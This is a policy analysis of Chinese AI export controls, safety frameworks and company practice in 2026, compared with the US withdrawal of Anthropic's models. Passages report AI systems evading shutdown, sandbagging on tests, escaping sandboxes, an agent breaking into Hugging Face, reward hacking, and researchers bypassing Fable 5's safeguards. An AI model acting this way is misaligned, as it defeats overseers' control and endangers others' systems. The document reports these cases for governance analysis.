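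Several Chinese experts told Webster that China can wait because American companies, with stronger models, should encounter new dangers first. This would give Beijing roughly six months to learn from an American incident before a Chinese model reached the same level. The plan depends on American companies noticing the danger and disclosing it promptly. Six months is also little time for officials to agree on a rule and apply it, and the delay does not help with a danger that arises from how a particular Chinese model was built.

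### The tiered proposal and the July talks

Cheung and Wang describe one version of the scholars' tiered compromise, which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court:

- Developers would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with the authorities.
- Frontier and strategic technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
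- Core national security technology would generally stay closed, with limited release under strict conditions.

Another scholar, Huang Li, suggested a list of models that developers would not be allowed to publish. It would cover models whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This proposal comes closest to a rule on catastrophic risk because it would restrict models based on what people could do with them, whereas Chen's tiers depend more on how important the technology is to the state.

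Meanwhile, the commerce ministry was holding its talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks from June 2026 and says the NDRC was also involved. Officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

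The talks produced no immediate decision, but they alarmed people who depended on Chinese models. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts were warning that regulation might soon change. On a Sinica Podcast episode about Kimi K3, Trivium's analysts described the state as trying to balance competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability.

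Yuyuan Tantian later confirmed part of this account, writing that officials had begun drafting new export rules in the first half of 2026 and had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that the technical thresholds kept changing as the industry advanced and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The 2023 rules also changed during drafting and reflected companies' concerns, but this time most of the bargaining took place before the public saw a draft.

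### Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries published the result on October 16, 2026 as Announcement No. 48. It contains a draft list of technologies for the country's export control catalogue, which was open to public comment until November 15. It also requires exports of those technologies to be registered, with immediate effect.

The catalogue divides technologies into prohibited and restricted, as CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 edition. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and may export restricted ones only under conditions set out in other laws. In practice, this means they need a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

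The AI items cover much more than large models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists advanced AI chip design and voice recognition among them. The ban would cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, and the restrictions would cover AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how officials would separate these tools from a strong general model, which can do similar work.

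The draft would restrict exports of AI models partly according to their training data. Companies could not export a model trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most sensitive for national security, and would need a licence to export one trained on less sensitive "important data". These limits would apply to models of any size.

The other way depends on capability and scale. By Rong's account of the draft's annex, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

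- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The content rules and filing system have no such thresholds, so the draft is an important change in how Chinese regulators identify frontier models. The draft also sets separate numerical tests for AI agents. For example, it restricts an agent's planning technology if the agent can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them.

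The commerce ministry explained the exemptions in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Access through APIs, apps and websites does not count as exporting the model, because the technology stays on the company's servers. Lightweight versions that run on a customer's device are also exempt. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud would get an automatic licence.

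Open-source releases would also get automatic licences, which the ministry said are approved almost as soon as a company applies. Technology that companies or researchers have already made public is exempt. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports both this exemption and the limit on models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

The ministry gave safety as one reason for the controls, warning that malicious-code technology could reach non-state groups and threaten "humanity's common security". It also said that AI must always remain under human control. The lighter rule for open weights fits poorly with this aim, because selling an unpublished model to one foreign bank would require an ordinary licence, while publishing it for anyone to use, including criminals, would require only an automatic one.

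The rules make more sense as protection for Chinese technology. A private sale gives one foreign company an advantage that Chinese competitors may not share, while an open release builds the international ecosystem that Beijing wants. The rules could even lead more companies to publish their weights, because public technology is exempt. Rong notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, does not qualify for this exemption. Baidu could avoid some export paperwork by opening the model, but it could not withdraw the model afterward.

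### How registration works

From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before exporting any technology on the draft list. Exports that had begun but not finished by that date also need registration. The announcement gives four situations in which the duty applies:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad;
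- the owner or controller of the technology becomes a foreign person or company;
- the ministry specifically demands registration in some other case.

The third would catch another Manus before the sale went through. The last gives the ministry wide discretion.

The company enters its own details and the recipient's in an online system, along with the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement requires the company to provide this information but not to wait for permission to export. Yuyuan Tantian says the purpose is to learn about demand for technology exports in advance.

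The first known registrations came within a week. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and licensing for use overseas. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. "Registration" is the more accurate term under the announcement, but companies may see little difference if they expect trouble when officials dislike a registration.

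The evidence comes from one account linked to the state broadcaster, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax registered some recent models and some unreleased ones. It is less clear what DeepSeek registered. A headline linked from Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) shows that on October 20 the company published its internal software for running models, but that may have been unrelated to the registration.

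The quick registrations suggest that officials wanted to reassure foreign users. A securities analyst told Cailian Press that the route abroad for general-purpose open models had become clearer, and the founder of an AI start-up said that small companies used to guess at the limits and often held back. Concordia AI titled its October analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight". Clear rules add a step, but they could make it easier for small exporters to sell abroad.

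### Kimi K3 as an example

Kimi K3 is well above the 2 trillion parameter threshold, so its core technology would be restricted on that ground alone. It probably also met the ranking test at release. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's report, cites evaluators who placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. The ranking test is harder to apply, because leaderboards differ and a model can fall out of the top ten within weeks. But it can cover a strong model that is too small for the parameter test, such as the 1.6 trillion parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Rong places in the top ten.

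The compute test is probably the hardest to meet. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing power for a model's main training phase as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens it reads. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters every time, it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs after about 6 trillion tokens. But large Chinese models usually activate only a small part of the network at once. With 50 billion active parameters, an assumption for illustration, K3 would need about 333 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use.

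Chinese companies would also need a lot of hardware to pass this threshold. The 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly promised to DeepSeek would take about a year to reach it if they ran continuously at 40% of their maximum speed. The parameter and ranking tests will therefore probably apply to most leading Chinese models first.

What Moonshot may do with K3 depends on how the model reaches foreign users. The table compares K3 with a hypothetical unpublished successor of the same size.

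| Route abroad | Under the registration duty | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| K3's published weights | Exempt, because they were public before October 16 | Exempt |
| Open release of the successor | Registration | Automatic licence |
| Access to either model through an API or app | No registration | No licence |
| Successor on Moonshot's own cloud abroad | Probably registration | Automatic licence |
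| Unpublished successor on a foreign customer's servers | Registration | Ordinary licence, which officials could refuse |

A German manufacturer could therefore keep running its downloaded copy of K3 on its own servers. If it wanted Moonshot to install the unpublished successor there, Moonshot would have to apply for a licence. Moonshot could avoid this by offering the successor through an API, but the manufacturer would then have to send its data to Moonshot.

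These rules assume that Moonshot does not train the models on core or important data. They also leave some doubt about what counts as an open release. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have begun asking for a share of the revenue when outside companies host their open models. Officials could treat a release on those terms as open source or as an ordinary commercial licence, and the choice would matter a lot to Moonshot.

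### New knowledge and a way to tighten control

The new controls restrict only transfers abroad, including open-weight releases that foreigners can download. Moonshot can still train a model of any size, use it to help build the next one and sell access to Chinese customers, so the controls do little to slow frontier development directly. They could slow it indirectly if licences became hard to get, because developers would lose foreign revenue and the use of other companies' chips.

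The state learns more than it did before. A company has to know how much computing power it used and how large its model is to tell whether it must register. The ministry also learned from MiniMax's registration about models that were not yet public. But a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use has nothing to register, and the information the announcement requires is mainly commercial. The ministry could learn who is buying a model and for how much without learning whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

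Officials could tighten these controls quickly. They could delay the automatic licences, require a security assessment for them, as Chen proposed, or use their power to demand registration in further cases. The registration duty took effect the day the ministries announced it. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so.

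That power is useful only before publication. For Kimi K3, officials would have had 11 days between the model's launch and the release of its weights. A registration filed earlier would give them more time. But the commerce ministry would need technical staff or another agency to test the model, and a reason to prefer delay over the influence and foreign business that an open release can bring. Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and registration remains compulsory until the revised catalogue takes effect.

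## Catastrophic risk in Chinese rules and company practice

Chinese regulators and their technical advisers have published warnings about AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control since at least 2024, and these have become more specific each year. But no Chinese rule requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before training a model or using it internally. Companies have official advice on these dangers, and in 2026 a few began taking their own precautions.

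### The Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is China's main official account of AI risks. The committee writes it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, and has published a new version every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already warned that AI could help people without specialist knowledge design and make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it advised developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data. It treated loss of control as a future possibility, in which an AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take power from humans. It also suggested registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, but did not specify the level.

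Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that TC260's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework gave substantial attention to frontier risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as more of a declaration of goals and principles. Both descriptions are fair, because TC260 named the right dangers but gave companies little to measure themselves against.

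TC260 released the second version on September 15, 2025, after large models had begun to work as agents and small open models had become easier to obtain. The new version added preventing loss of control to the governing principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but considered the proposed remedies for that abuse weak.

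On loss of control, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and of models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. Some models reportedly broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to get better scores. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer network, and that AI has begun to show signs of speeding up its own improvement.

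| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | AI could help non-experts make weapons | Models could spread weapons knowledge | Call for shared norms on catastrophic risks, and more on cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | A possible future danger | A governing principle | Examples from tests and real incidents |
| Open weights | Flaws can pass to models built on a faulty one | Criminals could abuse open models | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
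| Agents | No separate treatment | One reason for the update | Four groups of risks and an appendix on managing them |

In the 2026 version, TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules and users cannot adjust those rules. A regulator who accepts the criticisms of both open and closed models has no obvious reason to prefer either kind of release. This is consistent with Beijing's decision to keep open weights legal while it decides which models to treat differently.

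The framework's opening principles still call innovation and development the "first priority", with preventing risk as the starting point and aim of governance. TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's safety risks. A Chinese developer could therefore present a faster move to domestic chips as a safety measure, even if it didn't make its models safer.

None of the three versions is legally binding, so the CAC cannot fine a company just for ignoring the advice. The 2026 version includes guidelines for research and development, which cover work that the filing system leaves out. These guidelines are useful to companies that want to be careful, but they give officials no right to inspect companies that ignore them.

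### Binding rules and official advice

China's other instruments on AI safety range from national law to the proposals of legal scholars.

| Instrument | Status | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) | Law | No new duties |
| Ethics review rules (March 2026) | Binding | Ethics committees, with expert review of high-risk projects |
| Supreme People's Court opinion (September 2026) | Guidance for courts | Clearer liability after harm |
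| Emergency-response guidelines (September 2025) | Advice | Plans, drills, monitoring and incident reports |
| CAC warnings (2026) | Advice | No new duties |
| Draft AI laws by scholars | Proposals | None so far |

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only national statute in the table, but its new article on AI gives developers no new obligations and does not mention specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote.

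The ethics review rules come closest to a binding check on research. Organisations must set up ethics committees and send high-risk projects to outside experts, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A committee could object to a dangerous project before training begins. However, reviewing a research plan can't replace testing the trained model, whose abilities often surprise its developers. A committee inside the company also has to stand up to the managers who want the project.

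TC260's emergency-response guidelines cover forbidden content, data breaches, and attacks on AI systems, and sort incidents into four levels. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and tell regulators about significant incidents. If necessary, they should suspend the service or retrain the model.

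The guidelines mention cyberattacks only briefly and do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Concordia AI still expects the reporting channels and response teams to help with such dangers later. They might, but suspending a service works only while the company controls the model, so it would not stop an agent that had copied itself to other computers or an open model that thousands of people had downloaded.

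The CAC has begun to warn about more extreme dangers. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. These warnings do not oblige companies to act, but Chinese managers pay attention to the concerns of the agency that approves their products.

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on liability in AI disputes. It relies on existing laws such as the Civil Code and explains how judges should assess fault, evidence and the responsibility of platforms (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). It covers deepfakes, disclosure of personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and self-driving car accidents (Lv, *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, 2026).

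Clearer liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary harm, because they can expect to pay for it. It is less effective against catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything a start-up owns, and a victim of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used.

A general AI law could fill some of these gaps, but it still has no official draft. Zhang Linghan, who leads one of the groups writing proposals for such a law, argues that legislation is evolving and has not stalled. In essays described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she interprets the vaguer wording of recent legislative plans as a shift towards adding AI provisions to many existing laws, such as the road traffic law. The Cybersecurity Law already has such provisions, but so far this approach has produced no duty to look for dangerous capabilities.

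The scholars' own proposals go further. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in early 2026 the two leading drafting groups both published articles on extreme risks. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants foundation model developers to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophic loss of control. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law calls for safety standards for frontier technology, warning systems and accountability for extreme risks. Some scholars now belong to both groups, so a future government draft could well include these ideas.

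Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models, which it would sort by capability and by how widely they could spread. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that this could change quickly after a jump in capability. The *Science* article with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba likewise suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. People who advise the government on AI law and people inside the companies are therefore aware of the gap.

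For now, a developer can legally train a model capable of finding software vulnerabilities, and use it internally, without first checking how dangerous it is. The content standard for public services does not list that danger either.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies (16 by some accounts), including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body linked to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and support research on frontier risks.

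The promises resemble those of American and European companies, but they do not specify which test result would make a company delay a model. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents. The alliance also tests products and collects good practices from cloud companies. It can embarrass members that break their promises but cannot fine them.

China also has a counterpart to the British and US government AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It links existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and does not have a large testing staff of its own. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

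So far the association has mainly given Chinese experts a common voice, especially abroad. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, the association hosted the first plenary session devoted to AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The association has no authority to demand access to a company's unreleased model, and a regulator would need that access to detect such misuse early.

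The most detailed Chinese safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, working with Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both. The industry commitments do not link test results to a decision to stop in this way. The framework covers seven dangers, including cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

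*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds tested ways of reducing these risks. But Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot make Moonshot or DeepSeek adopt its red lines, because it does not regulate them. Its influence comes partly from its director, Zhou Bowen, who since March 2026 has also chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety.

### GLM-5.3, Kimi and ByteDance

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese company slowing down for safety. On August 14, 2026, Zhipu said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards with security partners it had vetted. It had already trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems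 to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. However, Zhipu waited only three days longer than Moonshot had with Kimi K3.

Two weeks can be enough for partners to find and repair some vulnerable software before criminals get the model, but that does not prevent later misuse. Once the weights are public, Zhipu can no longer screen or monitor their use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations have to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

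Zhipu also chose the length of the delay and decided whether the results were good enough. No regulator is publicly known to have ordered it to wait. The company also had good commercial reasons to advertise the model's hacking skills, since security firms are potential customers. Still, a company that names a dangerous capability and postpones a release because of it makes it harder for competitors to claim that doing so is impractical.

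At the end of October, three months after Moonshot published K3's weights, Concordia AI reported that the company had limited Kimi's help with cyber offence. The new limits can protect against misuse of Moonshot's own service and future models, but they don't affect copies of K3 that people downloaded in July.

Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, discusses a different kind of safety incident that also involved Kimi K3, in which the model escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a test away from other systems. Such an escape could happen long before the company files the model for public release.

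ByteDance set up a new safety department in 2026, according to Concordia AI's October briefing. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, so the department could have a dangerous version changed or withdrawn even after launch. The department's value depends on whether it can delay a release that the rest of the company wants. The same briefing describes how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix this, because customers do not want an agent that cheats, but the work could also make more capable models easier to control.

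### What tests of Chinese models found

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy that worked on the red-line framework, also runs a platform that regularly tests models from Chinese and foreign companies. It gives each model a risk index based on what the model can do in four dangerous areas and how well its safeguards work. The first report, summarised in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, compared the highest index recorded so far with the highest a year earlier.

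| Area | Rise in the highest risk index over one year |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures depend on the riskiest model in each area, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined in some areas, including cyber offence. A Chinese developer can evidently reduce its models' risk while continuing to improve them.

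In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is plausible, because companies can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons much as they train it to refuse political requests. Keeping an agent from deceiving its developers is harder, and nobody has a reliable way to do it.

In its next update, in August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The indices can rise even when safeguards improve. For example, if a new model agrees to half as many harmful requests as the old one but succeeds three times as often when it tries, it will complete 50% more harmful tasks.

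Some of the increase may come from a change in measurement, since Concordia AI had launched the second version of its platform less than four weeks earlier. Running the old tests on the new models would show how much. Concordia AI earns its income from AI safety advice, so it benefits from greater concern about safety, but it also needs good relations with Chinese officials and companies. These interests conflict, which makes a deliberate bias either way less likely.

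American government tests have found weak safeguards in Chinese models too. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*. One DeepSeek model complied with every request in a set about hacking and online scams, such as taking over webcams and running romance frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers American export controls and promotes American industry. The article argues for restrictions on Chinese models, so its selection of results may favor the most damaging ones.

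British and American testers found Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, Lawfare reports. The evaluation is harder to dismiss as American promotion because British testers took part. K3 also has weak safeguards against hacking, so abilities that American companies had offered with restrictions half a year before became available in a form that no company can monitor.

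The lag does give defenders some time. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote that they have "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The institute also found that open models trailed by more in some other tests than in its narrow cyber tasks, so their scores on short exercises may overstate how well they would carry out a long attack. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open models.

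China's official AI tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In February 2026 it added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The first results that year covered agents running on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this pattern after years of content regulation.

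CAICT had planned tests in only some of its new categories for the first half of 2026. ChinAI explains that companies register for these assessments voluntarily. CAICT usually publishes the results without naming the companies, which encourages them to take part because they do not lose customers over a bad score. But buyers cannot use the results to avoid the worst products, and outsiders cannot tell whether a leading developer has improved.

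The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, grades AI companies on their safety practices. The December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C-plus. The index credits Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risks, but describes external reviews across the industry as far from independent.

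For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies again scored lowest on their plans for preventing a very capable system from escaping human control, one of the categories that matter most here. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among four companies that did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades rely largely on public information, so a secretive company may score worse than its internal work deserves, although outsiders cannot count on safety work that it keeps secret.

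The American, British and Chinese testers all found safeguards that failed against harmful requests, though these evaluators disagree about a lot and several have political or commercial reasons to emphasise danger. The evidence on loss of control is weaker, because testers have to infer from artificial situations how a model would behave with real power.

### Are binding rules on the way?

This record could mean that regulators are preparing binding rules on frontier safety step by step, as they did for content. The CAC often works through TC260's technical documents before it asks for new law. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to put the first framework into practice. At the first meeting of its AI safety working group, in March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity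 response team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre, all of which could help enforce future standards.

Xi Jinping has publicly supported this work. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", along with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI and therefore looks for encouraging statements. The speech is still important because Chinese officials look to the top leader for signals.

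The other reading is that frontier safety guidance remains advisory while development comes first. In a report described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave self-awareness and loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It accepted that the harm could be very severe but thought it unlikely in the near term. The safety working group's priorities for 2026 included agents, guardrails, AI companions and personal data, but had no separate item on biological weapons or loss of control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

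Officials may also have become more worried since CAICT made that ranking. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, some Chinese media presented this as another case of dangerous American AI, while others asked how Chinese organisations should protect themselves, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. TC260 then included such break-ins in its 2026 framework. By December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

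The comparison with content rules is imperfect, though, because the government created a binding, enforceable duty on content before TC260 wrote its content tests. Companies took those tests seriously because they needed a filing number. TC260 has also written much of the technical advice on frontier safety, but no law requires companies to follow it to train or use a model.

The record therefore fits the second reading better for now. Regulators have made real preparations, and their three increasingly detailed frameworks suggest an interest in the subject. But they have not accepted any delay to a frontier model for the sake of safety. Contributors to a DigiChina forum on Xi's speech were unsure whether the speech would lead to more technical safety research or simply to tighter control of the industry.

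The first binding rules would most likely apply at public release, where the CAC could add questions about weapons and cyberattacks to its existing tests. A change to the national standard's list of risks would be a strong sign of this. Extending these tests to training and internal use would be a much bigger step, because the CAC would have to end the research exemption that companies gained in 2023 and find models that nobody has submitted for approval.

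## Whether Chinese firms are easier to restrain than American ones

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models within hours. Earlier that year, it was reasonable to think that Beijing could take a leading AI model off the market overnight and that Washington could not. As far as outsiders know, no Chinese regulator has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model this way. The two governments still differ on all four conditions of restraint.

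| Condition | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Broad powers and little court review, but no rule aimed at dangerous models before release | Export law that officials stretched to cover AI models and that a court could narrow |
| Knowledge | Little until a company applies to release a model | Voluntary early access, and safety reports to California |
| Capacity | Long practice with political content, less with weapons or hacking | Government testers with access to leading models, though the new federal benchmark covers only hacking |
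| Willingness | Proven for finance, data and content, untested for a dangerous model | Shown against one company, for 18 days |

### How Washington withdrew a model

Until June, the federal government had been moving towards giving itself early access to new models, with no power to block them. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on this in May, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China, according to Just Security. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it more widely, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final version allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

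Trump signed that version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer such a model for government testing and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The order has no equivalent test for biological weapons or loss of control. One clause bars using it to require a licence for developing or releasing a model.

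On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

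The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

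Officials could act this fast because they used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. The US government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But the letter gave no technical details, and Rozenshtein, a law professor who thought the legal theory plausible, called the facts murky.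 If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had the authority and the will to act but misjudged the danger.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which the threat of another shutdown could have spoiled. Chinese officials had the same kind of leverage over Ant in 2020.

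### A licence without a licensing law

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, calls this "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) and makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. After June 12, a developer that receives a "voluntary" request knows what could happen if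 it refuses.

The American arrangement closely parallels China's filing system, which also works as a licence without being called one. The American version is harder for a company to predict, because China at least publishes the standard a model must meet. The White House reportedly finished its framework by August 1 and has kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government replied that all 30 relevant records were exempt from disclosure, including a seven-page framework dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

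Conner's organisation opposes the Trump administration on most issues, and the argument rests on two companies' experience over a few weeks. "Veto" may also be a better word than "licence", because a licence normally applies to everyone in an industry, and Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* comes close to this view, and criticises the decision for being arbitrary, coming after the model's release and following no agreed threshold.

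The veto might not survive in court. Export law restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though an expert could likewise reconstruct the source code from it with enough work.

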